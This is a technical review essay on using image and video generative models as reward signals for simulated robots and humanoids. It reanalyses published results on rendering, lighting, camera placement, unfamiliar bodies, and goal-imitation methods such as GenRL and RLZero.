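The CLIP results make a benefit plausible. Grass and sky are common behind people and dogs in photographs, and Fathi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion classified objects better against backgrounds that suited them. The ground may also help Video-TADPoLe recognize forward movement. If the camera follows the agent, the agent stays in the middle of the picture whether it walks forward or steps on the spot, and only the ground moving past shows the difference. The ground would need a visible pattern to provide this cue, but the pattern wouldn't have to be realistic.

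Realistic scenery also doesn't guarantee that a reward will work. Rocamonde and colleagues reached 100% on kneeling with a large CLIP model. Luo and colleagues trained a humanoid with the same model as a baseline, and 48% of the 25 people who watched the resulting video thought that it matched "a person kneeling", compared with 64% for TADPoLe. The two experiments used different humanoids, prompts, learning algorithms, training lengths (10 million steps in the first, 2 million in the second) and measures of success. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the scenery, but it shows how far a rendering result can shift when the rest of the setup changes.

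### Plain rendering in Meta-World

Luo and colleagues did not change the appearance of Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark, and they highlight TADPoLe's success on it despite the unfamiliar rendering. If the reward does work on such images, the rendering gap matters less than the CLIP results suggest.

The claim needs checking because an agent could ignore the images and learn from the simulator's sparse signal, which rewards only a completed task. The paper's appendix reports how well the sparse signal works without image-based reward. The table gives the average success rate over ten training runs. All three methods scored 0% on two further tasks, inserting a peg and placing an object on a shelf.

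| Task | Sparse signal alone | With TADPoLe | With CLIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Close door | 99.7% | 100% | 79.7% |
| Open drawer | 74.7% | 45.3% | 10.0% |
| Close drawer | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 94.3% | 74.0% | 9.7% |
| Close window | 93.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Push coffee mug | 46.3% | 18.6% | 4.0% |
| Press button | 86.7% | 73.0% | 30.0% |
| Soccer | 12.7% | 25.0% | 5.3% |
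| Pull lever | 0% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 50.6% | 42.2% | 20.8% |

Adding TADPoLe lowered the average by about 8 points, and adding the CLIP reward lowered it by about 30. The paper's main text compares only the two image-based rewards, reporting averages of 50.6% for TADPoLe and 25.0% for CLIP over the ten tasks in the table. The sparse signal alone averages 60.7% on those tasks.

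TADPoLe beat the sparse signal by more than a percentage point on only two tasks, soccer and opening the door. The door task is the best evidence for TADPoLe, since neither alternative ever opened the door. TADPoLe's average success rate there was 40% with a standard deviation of 49 points, which would result if four of its ten runs always succeeded and six always failed. If TADPoLe made no difference, and four of the twenty runs (ten with it and ten without) were going to succeed anyway, all four would be TADPoLe runs about 4% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a task chosen in advance, but it is less so for the best of twelve tasks.

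In these tasks, an image-based reward can lead the agent away from the goal before the agent has ever reached it. Suppose the frames score 0.6 when the arm hovers beside the window and 0.4 when it presses against the handle. The agent learns to hover, so it may never push the window shut by accident and discover the success signal. The sparse signal alone would not discourage it from trying the handle.

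The rendering cannot be blamed for all of this. Luo and colleagues did not train in a more realistic version of Meta-World, so their results do not isolate the effect of rendering. A single frame also cannot show the direction of motion, so a half-open window fits "opening a window" and "closing a window" equally well, even with photographic textures. The Meta-World results show that TADPoLe tolerates plain rendering better than the CLIP reward does, but they are weak evidence that its reward is robust to such rendering, because most of the successes would have happened without that reward.

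### The same motion with a different bird

Work outside reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence that a generator confuses appearance with motion. *MotionPhysics* (Wang, Zadrożny and colleagues, 2026) used a text prompt and the video generator CogVideoX to tune the material properties of simulated objects, such as their stiffness. Score distillation can adjust these properties instead of an image or 3D shape. This works because the program can trace each pixel back through the renderer and the simulator to the stiffness that produced it.

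In one experiment, researchers simulated an elastic bird, then changed its colour from red to blue and, in another version, removed its tail and beak. With the same material properties, all versions moved alike, and the encoded videos had the same overall structure with small local differences. The researchers then tuned the material separately for each version, using the same prompt. Ordinary score distillation led to visibly different motions, which showed that the bird's appearance had affected the choice of material, although that choice should have depended only on how the bird moved.

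Their alternative, learnable motion distillation, kept the motions consistent. It slightly scrambles the object's colours and geometry during training, so that no particular look persists. It then passes the encoding of the rendered video and the generator's cleaned-up version of that encoding through a small trainable network, which is meant to smooth over local differences in appearance, and compares the results.

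The bird experiment is close to the ideal test for a generative reward, but the evidence is thin. The paper shows the diverging motions only in pictures and doesn't measure how far they diverge. The researchers also ran each optimisation only once. Score distillation draws random noise at every step, so two runs on the same red bird might also have diverged. The alternative method's consistent motion doesn't rule this out, since a method that hardly changed the starting values would also give consistent motion.

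A user study in the same paper also supports this. Participants watched pairs of videos and chose the one with the more realistic response to a force. They preferred MotionPhysics to DreamPhysics, an earlier method that uses score distillation, in 70% of comparisons for real-world scans, 80% for human-designed objects and 95% for AI-generated ones. The human-designed objects have uniform colours instead of detailed textures, much like the bodies in a robot simulator. The advantage was larger for objects that look less like photographs, as one would expect if score distillation depends on a familiar look. But the two systems also differ in how they choose the starting material, which could explain part of the pattern. When Wang, Zadrożny and colleagues changed only the training objective, an automatic score of how well the video fits the prompt rose from 0.1813 to 0.1818. They argue, fairly,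 that such scores are poor at detecting differences in motion, but this leaves the pictures as the main evidence.

A reinforcement learning reward uses the generator differently, giving the agent only a number and no direction in which to change the frame. Still, the bird test supports the concern that appearance can alter which motion scores best, even if the appearance stays the same throughout training.

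### Lighting

Lighting is the least studied of these factors. Rocamonde and colleagues changed colours and the camera, and Luo and colleagues changed the ground and the sky. Neither paper reports a run in which only the lighting changed, so its effect cannot be compared with the 55 points for colour.

The nearest test, *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is a question-answering benchmark built from a simulated robot's view of household chores. In the forward task, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) is given the first image and an ordered list of changes, such as a drawer opening, and must put the shuffled later images in order. In the inverse task, the model is given the images in order and must sort the changes. The score is the share of neighbouring steps that the model gets right.

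The researchers rendered 300 questions in four ways and gave them to GPT-5 mini. The standard version used ray tracing, which follows simulated rays of light through the scene. One variant switched off reflections and the stage lights, another used a more accurate method called path tracing, and in the third an image generator redrew the frames in the style of photographs. The model's scores on the variants did not differ significantly from its score on the standard version (all p ≥ 0.2), and the open model InternVL3.5-241B gave similar results. Recolouring the robot, even with a new random colour in every frame, also made no significant difference. On 960 questions from real videos, InternVL3.5-241B did about as well as in the simulator. In the forward task, for example, it scored 80% on the shortest sequences and 26% on the longest, compared with 76% and 25% on simulated images.

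This result may differ from that of the kneeling experiment because the two start from very different images. ENACT's plainest variant is still a ray-traced, furnished home, while MuJoCo's humanoid is a set of capsules on a bare floor. Rendering may matter a great deal until the model can recognise what is in the scene, and little after that. The tasks also differ. A model can tell that a drawer has opened by noticing one large change, whereas a reward model has to rank thousands of nearly identical poses, and training then pushes the agent towards any errors in the ranking. ENACT could also have missed a rendering effect as large as 0.06, since a fall of that size in the score was not statistically significant in a separate test with a raised camera.

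For a generative reward, there is a specific reason to expect lighting to matter. A diffusion model sees the frame through noise, and low contrast disappears first. Suppose that an arm differs from its background by a contrast $c$ at each of $N$ positions in the image encoding. With the mixing formula used for noisy images, the arm's visibility to an ideal detector is

$$D = c\,\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}}$$

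Halving the contrast halves $D$, and so does reducing the number of positions to a quarter. A real network does worse than an ideal detector, but both changes should affect it in the same direction.

Flat light on a body of one colour can bring $c$ close to zero where the pose matters. An arm crossed over the chest is seen against the chest, so only shading and shadow separate the two. In the main experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues, the humanoid never learned to cross its arms (0%) and put its hands on its hips in only 64% of episodes. The paper attributes this to CLIP's difficulty with subtle differences between poses that all look like standing. Better light, or arms in a different colour from the torso, might have made the differences less subtle, but the paper does not test this.

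Shadows also show whether a body part is touching the floor, because a gap appears between a raised knee and its shadow. Without shadows, a low body close to a single camera can look like a raised body further away. A hard shadow can also do harm, because it adds a dark shape that moves with the agent, and the model may treat it as an object. MotionPhysics does not model shadows and lists this as a limit on its visual realism. Whether shadows help more than they harm is an open question that a few training runs with different lights could answer.

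### What the camera leaves out

A camera can limit a reward in a way that no improvement in the model can repair. If two body positions $s$ and $s'$ produce the same image $o$, then any reward computed from that image alone has the same expected value for both:

$$o(s) = o(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[r(s)] = \mathbb{E}[r(s')]$$

The usual cause is occlusion, where one part of the scene hides another. A hand behind the back could be open, closed or holding something, and a front view won't show which. In a side view, the near leg hides the far one, so a humanoid on one knee can look like it is on two. Positions that look the same get the same reward, so the agent will learn whichever is easier to reach, even if it isn't the intended one.

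Framing causes a milder version of the same problem. A camera that is too close cuts off the feet, and an agent that walks away may leave the view of a fixed camera. Rocamonde and colleagues could use a fixed camera because kneeling and the splits happen on the spot. A walking task needs either a camera that follows the agent or a wide view, which makes the agent small in the image.

Small subjects are a particular problem for Stable Diffusion because its encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one position. A frame of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, so a humanoid 128 pixels tall spans 16 positions, and its hand may fit within a single one. If the camera moves twice as far away, the body spans 8 positions and covers a quarter of the area. By the formula above, each limb then becomes half as visible through the noise. The body's share of the score also shrinks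 to about a quarter of what it was, because TADPoLe averages over the whole frame, while the random variation from the background remains. Enlarging a low-resolution render does not help, since enlarging adds no detail.

ENACT's camera tests fit this account. GPT-5 mini did significantly better with the standard aperture setting of 40 than with 60, 80 or a fisheye lens (p ≤ 0.01 for each). A narrower setting of 30 made no significant difference. Raising the camera by 0.5 m from its normal height of 1.75 m lowered the score in the forward task by 0.13, while lowering it by 0.25 m had no significant effect.

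Wang, Huang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards human-like vision, which the models acquired from pictures taken at eye level with ordinary lenses. That may partly explain the result, especially for the fisheye lens, which bends straight lines. But the wider settings also make everything in the image smaller. With the rest of the camera unchanged, doubling the aperture from 40 to 80 doubles the width of the scene in the frame, so each object covers a quarter of its former area. The benchmark resizes all images to 512 by 512 pixels, which can make a cup or a drawer handle hard to see. A test that enlarged the images along with the field of view would separate the two explanations.

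The same models that were robust to every change in rendering were thus sensitive to the camera. For current vision-language models and reasonably detailed scenes, camera position and lens seem to deserve more attention than photorealism. This may not hold for Stable Diffusion, which is much smaller and performs a different task.

### Rewards from several cameras

One way to deal with occlusion is to film the agent from more than one side. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ViCLIP, a contrastive model for short videos. Its method, multi-view video reward shaping, adds a visual reward to the simulator's hand-written one. It places cameras at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° around a simulated humanoid and films one episode in nine from a randomly chosen camera.

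A simple average of the scores would favour whatever happened in front of the most flattering camera, since a frontal view often scores higher for the same behaviour. MVR therefore learns a function $f$ that scores body states, which contain no information about the camera. Take two filmed sequences with ViCLIP scores $\psi$ and $\psi'$, and let $\bar f$ and $\bar f'$ be the averages of $f$ over their states. Training brings two probabilities together:

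$$\sigma(\bar f - \bar f') \approx \sigma(\psi - \psi'), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each side estimates how likely it is that the first sequence fits the prompt better. A good run will sometimes lose to a bad one filmed from a better angle. Because the camera angle is random, these errors should largely cancel over many comparisons. A second training objective encourages similar internal representations for state sequences whose videos ViCLIP rates as similar.

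The researchers compared choosing a camera at random with using each camera alone, on four simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. The returns, which have a maximum of 1,000, are averages of three training runs.

| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Slide (walk over slopes) | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
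| Sit on a movable chair | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Camera position hardly matters for standing, but the best position beats the worst by about 300 points for running and 270 for sitting. Both side cameras did better than the other two for sitting, probably because the distance between the robot and the chair is easiest to see from the side. The two side views show nearly mirror images of the same body, so the differences between their results, 83 points for running and 65 for sitting, give a rough idea of the noise. Differences of that size mean little, but the 180° camera's 224-point lead over the next best in running is probably real.

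The paper reports that going from one view to four added 98 points for running, 96 for the slopes and 98 for sitting, enough to pass the benchmark's thresholds for success. These gains match the difference from the 90° camera. Compared with the best single camera for each task, the random choice scored 77 points higher on the slopes and 33 higher in sitting, but 126 lower in running. The spread between runs was often larger than the gains. So the main benefit of several cameras is that nobody has to know the best position beforehand, though a well-chosen single camera can be as good or better.

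Luo, Zhang and colleagues also filmed each episode from all four sides at once and gave ViCLIP the combined videos. This required four times as much rendering and encoding, and returns fell on all four tasks, to 511 in sitting, for example. They suggest that joining the videos disrupts the continuity of fast movements. In a task where the humanoid walks through a dense group of thin poles, MVR reached 956, compared with 602 for the hand-written reward alone. The gain under heavy occlusion is large, but it can't be attributed to the extra views without a single-camera version for comparison.

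The researchers tried adding a camera to the robot arm's wrist to show the contact between gripper and object up close. Average success over ten Meta-World tasks was 51% with the wrist camera and 54% without it. Pushing an object past a wall and unplugging a peg each rose from 60% to 80%, while pushing a block backward fell from 50% to 20%. With five runs per task, a single run changes the success rate by 20 points, so these results are at most a hint that close views suit tasks that depend on contact.

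All of these results come from adding the visual reward to a hand-written one. When the researchers removed the hand-written part, returns dropped below 10 on all four humanoid tasks. They conclude that the visual signal can complement a task reward but cannot replace it. Another possible explanation is that the visual reward, as published, is never positive. For a state $s$, it is the average of $\ln\sigma(f(s) - f(s'))$ over states $s'$ from the ten best sequences so far. Since $f$ lies between −1 and 1, the reward lies between about −2.13 and −0.13. In HumanoidBench, an episode normally ends when the robot falls, so an agent with only negative rewards gains by falling at once. Such an agent would get returns close to zero, however accurate ViCLIP was.

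The experiment therefore does not show whether several cameras would improve a reward computed only from images, as TADPoLe's is for the humanoid and the dog. In the published experiments, TADPoLe scores each frame from a single camera, and Luo and colleagues suggest simultaneous views as future work.

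## Bodies that the training images do not show

Recolouring a simulated body or moving the camera does not change the body's shape. A humanoid made of capsules still has no face or fingers, and a robot arm bolted to a table is still not attached to a person. The image model may fail to recognise such a body or may mistake it for something else. The body may also be unable to take the pose shown in the photographs, which no change to its surface can fix.

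*MimicDroid* (2025), a method for teaching a humanoid robot from videos of people, handles differences in movement and appearance separately. For movement, it computes joint angles that put the robot's wrists where the person's wrists were. For appearance, it hides random patches of the training images so that the policy relies less on details that only humans have. TADPoLe does neither. Its prompt describes a person or a dog, and the agent has to find by trial and error which of its own poses scores best.

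The MuJoCo humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg. When Rocamonde and colleagues trained it to do this with a CLIP reward, it succeeded in 0% of episodes, and further work on the prompt and settings brought no major improvement. They suspect that the task is very hard or even impossible because the humanoid's feet are round, but CLIP could equally be the cause. Training an agent with a hand-written reward for balancing on one leg could show which explanation is right. If that agent also fell over, a better image model would not help. When a pose is out of reach, training still continues, and the agent settles on whichever reachable pose scores highest, which may be ordinary standing.

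### TADPoLe's humanoid and dog

Luo and colleagues tested TADPoLe on poses for which the simulator has no built-in reward. They paid 25 people, recruited online and given no training, to watch one video from each trained agent and judge whether it matched the prompt. They used videos from the end of each agent's training, without picking the best ones. The table gives the share of people who said yes.

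| Prompt | TADPoLe | CLIP reward | LIV | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 60% | 52% | 28% | 4% |
| "a person doing splits" | 84% | 64% | 88% | 0% |
| "a person kneeling" | 64% | 48% | 4% | 0% |
| "a dog standing" | 84% | 16% | 0% | 40% |

LIV is a version of CLIP trained further on robot videos. Text2Reward uses no images. A language model (here GPT-3.5) writes its reward function as code, which reads the body's speed and joint positions directly.

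The dog is the clearest case, with 21 people against 4. On the lotus position, TADPoLe leads CLIP by only two people. Collecting 25 opinions about one video gives a precise measure of that video but little evidence about the next training run. TADPoLe's results vary between runs, so even the dog result needs repeating with several agents per method.

Participants also picked which of two videos looked more natural, one from TADPoLe and one from the CLIP reward. They picked TADPoLe's video 87.5% of the time for the standing dog, 70.8% for kneeling, and 62.5% for both the lotus position and the splits. With so few participants, chance could easily produce a 62.5% result.

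The simulator's hand-written reward provides a second measure for standing and walking. It is at most 1 per step, so the maximum return for a 300-step episode is 300. On "a person standing", TADPoLe averaged 254 and the CLIP reward 247, compared with 288 for an agent trained on the hand-written reward. The returns for walking differed much more.

| Reward used in training | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
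|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 275.1 | 280.1 |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.6 | 60.2 |
| ViCLIP | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| LIV | 0.7 | 16.9 |
| Text2Reward | 3.4 | 63.2 |

The Video-TADPoLe figures are averages of five runs with the best window length for each task, which flatters them slightly.

### Recognition and control

A trained agent succeeds only if the model scores the right poses highly and the agent learns to reach them. The dog scored 280 with the hand-written reward, so its body can walk and the learning algorithm can learn how to make it walk. Video-TADPoLe's 220-point shortfall must therefore come mainly from its reward.

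Poor recognition of the dog is only one possible reason. The prompt "a dog walking" doesn't give the video model a target speed, but the hand-written reward can depend on one, so a slow but convincing walk could lose points. The random noise in TADPoLe's score also makes learning harder, even if the score is right on average.

A return of 60 doesn't prove that the dog walks. Text2Reward's dog earned 63, but most participants said it did not match the prompt. Most accepted Video-TADPoLe's dog, which appeared to take steps. Their standard was not strict, though, since most also accepted the ViCLIP humanoid, which walked sideways with a lopsided posture.

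The frames that Luo and colleagues restored with Stable Diffusion bear more directly on recognition. Stable Diffusion kept the walking dog but redrew the collapsed one. At noise levels above 500 it began to invent content in both cases, but it still kept more of the original structure when the dog was walking. AnimateDiff restored the dog with a consistent texture and pose from frame to frame. All of these restorations used the prompt "a dog walking", so the word "dog" may have supplied details that the frame lacked. Restoring the same frames with the prompt "a horse walking" would show how much the results depend on the shape of the body in the frame.

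The humanoid results are some evidence that the model can distinguish parts of a capsule body. With "hands above head" or "hands on hips" added to the prompt, the agent learned visibly different arm positions. With "hands on hips", it had learned to stand by step 1.5 million and placed its hands correctly by step 2 million. For kneeling, it first went down on all fours and ended on one knee.

In *Articulated Kinematics Distillation from Video Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed the control problem. They fitted skeletons inside 29 animals and humanoids with complete surfaces, then used score distillation from CogVideoX to adjust the joint angles directly, without gravity or muscles. The four-legged animals moved their legs alternately when the prompt was for walking and in step when it was for running. A recognisable body and a good video model can therefore produce a plausible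 gait, although each body here started with a fixed forward speed.

The resulting bodies could still float above the ground or slide over it. Li and colleagues corrected this afterwards by searching in a simulator for joint commands that reproduced the motion under gravity and friction. A checkerboard floor also helped; without it, an ostrich hovered because the video model had no visual cue for where the ground was. This supports the idea that a simulated floor needs a visible pattern more than a realistic one.

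### Why the agent may stand still

For the prompt "a dog walking", whether an image matches the verb often depends on small differences in the legs. If the reward depends more on the noun than on the verb, the agent can end up motionless. Luo and colleagues note that TADPoLe offers no direct control over how much each word in the prompt affects the reward.

How much more walking earns than standing matters because learning to walk involves falling. Suppose that a standing dog earns 0.50 per step, a walking dog 0.55 and a collapsed dog 0.30. An agent that walks for a fraction $p$ of the episode and lies on the floor for the rest earns

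$$0.55\,p + 0.30\,(1-p)$$

per step. This beats standing still only if $p$ is above 0.8. If walking earned 0.70 instead, $p$ would need to exceed only 0.5. The reward ranks walking first in both cases, but a weak response to the verb means that a clumsy learner does better by standing still, and it may never practise enough to find out otherwise.

The ViCLIP dog took up one pose and held it for the whole episode, even though ViCLIP scores video and could in principle detect motion. The noun in the prompt may have dominated the score, or the window of eight consecutive frames may have covered too little time for a step to be visible. Luo and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

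Changing the noun in the prompt or training the model on still images of the new body may improve the score, but the agent still relies on the model to score an unfamiliar figure. Another approach is to turn the prompt into a picture of what this body should do and have the agent copy it.

### How GenRL draws the goal

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) generates such pictures in the simulator's visual style without using any captioned simulator video. It combines three networks with InternVideo2, a frozen contrastive model that turns an eight-frame clip or a sentence into a vector.

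The first network is a world model, which learns from recordings of the agent how its actions change the camera image. It compresses each frame into a state, predicts the next state from the action, and can decode a state back into a frame. Because it was trained only on images from this simulator, every frame it generates shows the agent's own body and surroundings.

InternVideo2 turns a recorded clip into a vector $e$, and the second network, the connector, learns to predict the world-model states of that clip from $e$. The training targets come from the clip itself, so it needs no separate label. After training, the connector converts any vector it receives into a sequence of simulator states.

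A sentence cannot directly replace the clip, because contrastive models place text vectors and video vectors in different regions of the space. The third network, the aligner, corrects for this. During training, it receives a clip's vector with random noise added and learns to recover the original. The noisy vectors replace the text vectors, which nobody has collected. Given a real prompt, the aligner moves the prompt's vector towards the region that the connector was trained on. Without the aligner, the average score over all tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an expert.

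The agent then practises inside the world model, with the reward

$$r_t = \cos\big(g(s^{\text{agent}}_{t+1}),\; g(s^{\text{target}}_{t+1})\big)$$

where $s^{\text{agent}}$ is the state that its action leads to, $s^{\text{target}}$ is the state that the connector produced from the prompt, and $g$ is the first layer of the network that draws frames. Both states describe the same body in the same simulator, so a difference in rendering cannot affect this comparison.

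An agent lying on the floor can't match a target sequence that begins with running. Mazzaglia and colleagues therefore slide the target along the agent's sequence to find where the target's first eight states fit best, and start the comparison there.

The rendering gap can still cause errors earlier in the process. If InternVideo2 gives nearly the same vector to a simulated walk and a simulated stumble, the connector has no basis for producing one rather than the other. The models also showed a bias towards human actions, so the prompts for the four-legged robot describe it as a spider.

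On 14 tasks that the recordings covered, GenRL averaged 0.80 over ten runs per task. A baseline that used the same world model and InternVideo2 but scored the agent's states directly against the text averaged 0.70. The best baseline without a world model reached 0.41. Most of GenRL's advantage over ordinary image-based rewards therefore comes from learning inside a world model, and a smaller part comes from drawing the goal first.

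GenRL also accepts video prompts, including videos of drawings and of animals with different bodies. Its targets often move slightly even when the prompt asks for a still pose, which is the opposite of the problem with the motionless dog. More seriously, it can generate only what its recordings contain. The simulated kitchen arm would reach for a cabinet but not open it, probably because no recording showed the cabinet open. For complex behaviour, the recordings had to include some examples from an expert agent.

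### How RLZero matches and imitates

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses GenRL's video generator but replaces the training that follows. Its method has three steps, called imagine, project and imitate.

In the first step, the generator turns the prompt into a short video. These frames can be blurred or show impossible poses, so the second step replaces each one with the most similar frame from the agent's past experience. SigLIP, a contrastive model related to CLIP, turns frames into vectors, and the program searches for the best match:

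$$o_t^{*} = \underset{o_t}{\arg\max}\;\cos\big(\mathcal{E}(o_{t-k:t}),\, \mathcal{E}(i_{t-k:t})\big)$$

Here $i$ is the generated video, $o$ runs through the recorded frames, and $\mathcal{E}$ is SigLIP's encoding of a short run of frames, usually three.

A single frame would not be enough to pick the right recording, because it does not show which way a foot is moving. Suppose a foot in the generated video moves forward from 10 to 20 to 30 cm. In one recording the foot does the same, and in another it moves backward from 50 to 40 to 30 cm. The last frames are identical, but only the first recording matches the video in all three frames.

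The program stored the joint positions and speeds with each recorded frame, so each matched frame comes with a complete body state. The agent has been in that state before, so its body can take that pose. But a sequence of matched states may not form a possible movement, because neighbouring states can come from different recordings.

The third step deals with this by finding a policy that visits similar states as often as its body allows. Before any prompt arrives, a general-purpose controller learns from the unlabelled recordings. It learns features $\varphi(s)$ of each state and a family of policies $\pi_z$, where $\pi_z$ does well on the reward $\varphi(s)\cdot z$. Choosing a behaviour then means choosing the vector $z$. Sikchi and colleagues reward each state by how much more common it is among the matched states, $\rho^E(s)$, than in the recordings as a whole, $\rho(s)$. The corresponding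 vector is

$$z = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\frac{\rho^E(s)}{\rho(s)}\,\varphi(s) = \sum_s \rho^E(s)\,\varphi(s)$$

which is simply the average feature vector of the matched states. No further training is necessary. RLZero takes about 25 seconds per prompt, most of it for the search, while GenRL takes three to five hours. The average ignores the order of the frames, so information about direction survives only in the speeds stored with each state. This makes the matching of short runs all the more important.

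### Results against reward-based methods

Sikchi and colleagues tried 25 prompts on four simulated bodies, with five runs per prompt. GPT-4o compared each video with one from a baseline agent trained on a SigLIP reward and chose the video that better matched the prompt.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| RLZero | 83.2% |
| GenRL | 76.8% |
| SigLIP image reward, another learning algorithm | 51.2% |
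| InternVideo2 video reward, best version | 44.8% |

The two methods that draw the goal first are well ahead of the two that score frames against text. RLZero won 104 times out of 125 and GenRL won 96, a difference too small to show that RLZero is better. An agent can also beat a weak baseline without following the prompt. Sikchi and colleagues cite agreement of up to 79.3% between such automatic judges and people, so some verdicts are probably wrong.

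RLZero also has a higher reported score than GenRL, 295 to 246, on a measure that rewards an agent for visiting the states RLZero's own search selected. RLZero is designed to aim for those states, so the score is weak evidence of which agent followed the prompt better.

Scoring the body directly is risky because an agent can raise its score without coming closer to the task, as another of their measurements shows. They used InternVideo2 to compute the similarity between each finished video and its prompt, and every method averaged between 0.908 and 0.936. An agent trained on InternVideo2's own score had the highest average, although it had won only 44.8% of its comparisons. RLZero averaged 0.933. The similarity was often high even when the behaviour clearly differed from the prompt.

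Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation avoids this kind of exploitation because it has a definite target. But this is true only of the imitation step. If the generated video or the matching is wrong, the agent will imitate the wrong target.

### Videos of other bodies

RLZero's search needs only a video, so it can skip the generator and start from an existing video of a different body. The researchers used 17 clips, some from YouTube and some AI-generated, including yoga poses, an animated cartwheel and a cat doing a handstand. All the candidate frames show the same stick figure, which looks nothing like a person on YouTube. This difference should lower the frames' similarities to the video by roughly equal amounts, so the pose can still decide which frame ranks first.

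RLZero beat SMODICE, an imitation method, in 80% of comparisons on a two-dimensional humanoid and in all 35 on a three-dimensional one. On the two-dimensional humanoid, it won only one of five comparisons for the downward-facing dog pose and two of five for a backflip. Both methods received the same matched frames, so a bad match would mislead both. The comparisons therefore test the imitation step and can't show how often the matching was right.

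Prior movement data for these bodies also helped. The controller for the three-dimensional humanoid was trained on a large collection of recorded human movement. For the two-dimensional humanoid, random exploration produced few meaningful behaviours, so the researchers added recordings from agents trained with hand-written rewards. RLZero didn't need text labels for any of the clips, but it still depended on earlier training in how to move each body.

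### Where RLZero fails

The generator has only 43 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It could not generate a walker kicking, a four-legged robot doing a bunny hop or a stick figure raising its hand while standing in place. Sikchi and colleagues expect larger models to fix this, though they would still need recordings that contain these movements.

The search fails in ways that resemble the problems of generative rewards. It sometimes matches the background instead of the body, and it confuses body parts that look alike. The walker's head and legs are almost the same shape, differing slightly in width, so the search can return a frame in which they have swapped places. New scenery would not fix the second problem, but colouring the head differently might.

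A person can spot these failures before the agent acts by looking at the generated video and the matched frames to see which step went wrong, whereas a bad reward may become apparent only after hours of training. Generating and matching frames also seems to improve the result. When Sikchi and colleagues skipped both steps and mapped the prompt straight to a policy, the walker's share of wins fell from 91.4% to 65.7%.

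### Letting the generator draw a human

More recent work on humanoid robots has the video model generate a person instead of the robot, because people are the most common body in its training data. In *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026), the prompt specifies one adult, visible from head to toe and filmed by a static camera. Software then reconstructs the person's movement from the video and uses geometry to fit it to the robot's proportions.

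*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes generated videos of people as too noisy, and the bodies in them as too distorted, for direct use as training data. Its policy, GenMimic, instead learns from existing recordings of real human movement and is built to tolerate errors in the generated videos it later follows. With this approach, the video model generates a human body instead of an unfamiliar robot body, but the robot's joints must correspond closely to human joints. A lone arm or a four-legged robot would need a different way to convert human movement into its own.

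## Wording the prompt to fit the rendering

Drawing a picture of the goal first requires extra networks and recordings, whereas rewording a prompt takes almost no effort. New wording might shift the model's prediction towards pictures that look more like the simulator's, for example by naming the simulated body more accurately or by naming the image style. A program can also score a second prompt that describes the scene without the task, and subtract that score from the first prompt's.

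### Naming the body

Prompts in published experiments use quite different names for similar bodies. Luo and colleagues call the humanoid "a person" in TADPoLe, while Rocamonde and colleagues call theirs "a humanoid robot". In their 2025 study of ways to adapt video models, Luo and colleagues list two nouns for the humanoid and two for the dog. They also name the robot arm, which their earlier prompts left out.

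| Body | TADPoLe | CLIP reward | 2025 adaptation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | "a person walking" | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | "humanoid" or "action figure", walking |
| Dog | "a dog walking" | not tested | "dog" or "pharaoh hound", walking |
| Robot arm | "opening a door" | not tested | "a robot arm opening a door" |

An action figure has jointed plastic limbs and smooth, evenly coloured surfaces, so a photograph of one looks more like a capsule body than a photograph of a person does. Using the closer noun should therefore shrink $s$, the part of the prompt's shift $d = m + s$ that comes from the unfamiliar look. A pharaoh hound is lean and has a short coat, so naming that breed may similarly suit a smooth simulated dog. Adding "a robot arm" to a prompt about opening a door could help because captions about opening doors mostly accompany pictures of people. Without it, the prompt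 may pull the prediction towards a person who isn't in the frame.

A noun that matches the rendering more closely can also have a drawback. For example, people photograph action figures on shelves far more often than they film them walking, so a video model has probably learned little about how an action figure walks.

None of these studies changed only the noun, so none measured the effect of the wording. Comparing results between papers doesn't isolate that effect either. On nine Meta-World tasks, the frozen video model in the 2025 study averaged 39.8% with "a robot arm" in the prompt, while single-frame TADPoLe averaged 56.2% without those words. But the two experiments also used different generators, noise levels and numbers of training runs.

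The walking results are no more helpful. For the frozen model, the 2025 study lists almost the same returns and standard deviations as the TADPoLe paper, so Luo and colleagues probably reused the earlier runs, in which the prompts were "a person walking" and "a dog walking". If so, the adapted models in the same table may differ from the frozen one in the nouns used in their prompts as well as in their training.

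A direct test would take little work because it requires no new agents. Someone could take saved frames of a humanoid kneeling and standing, score each frame with the prompts "a person kneeling", "a humanoid robot kneeling" and "an action figure kneeling", and see which prompt best separates the two poses.

Research on another kind of reward model suggests the test would be worthwhile. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models rate recordings of real robots from 1 to 5 for progress towards a written goal. The researchers reworded the goal for the same recording, and three language models checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. When the paraphrases only swapped in synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave 15% of the recordings a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The share rose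 to 30% when the paraphrases described the result instead of the action, or the reverse.

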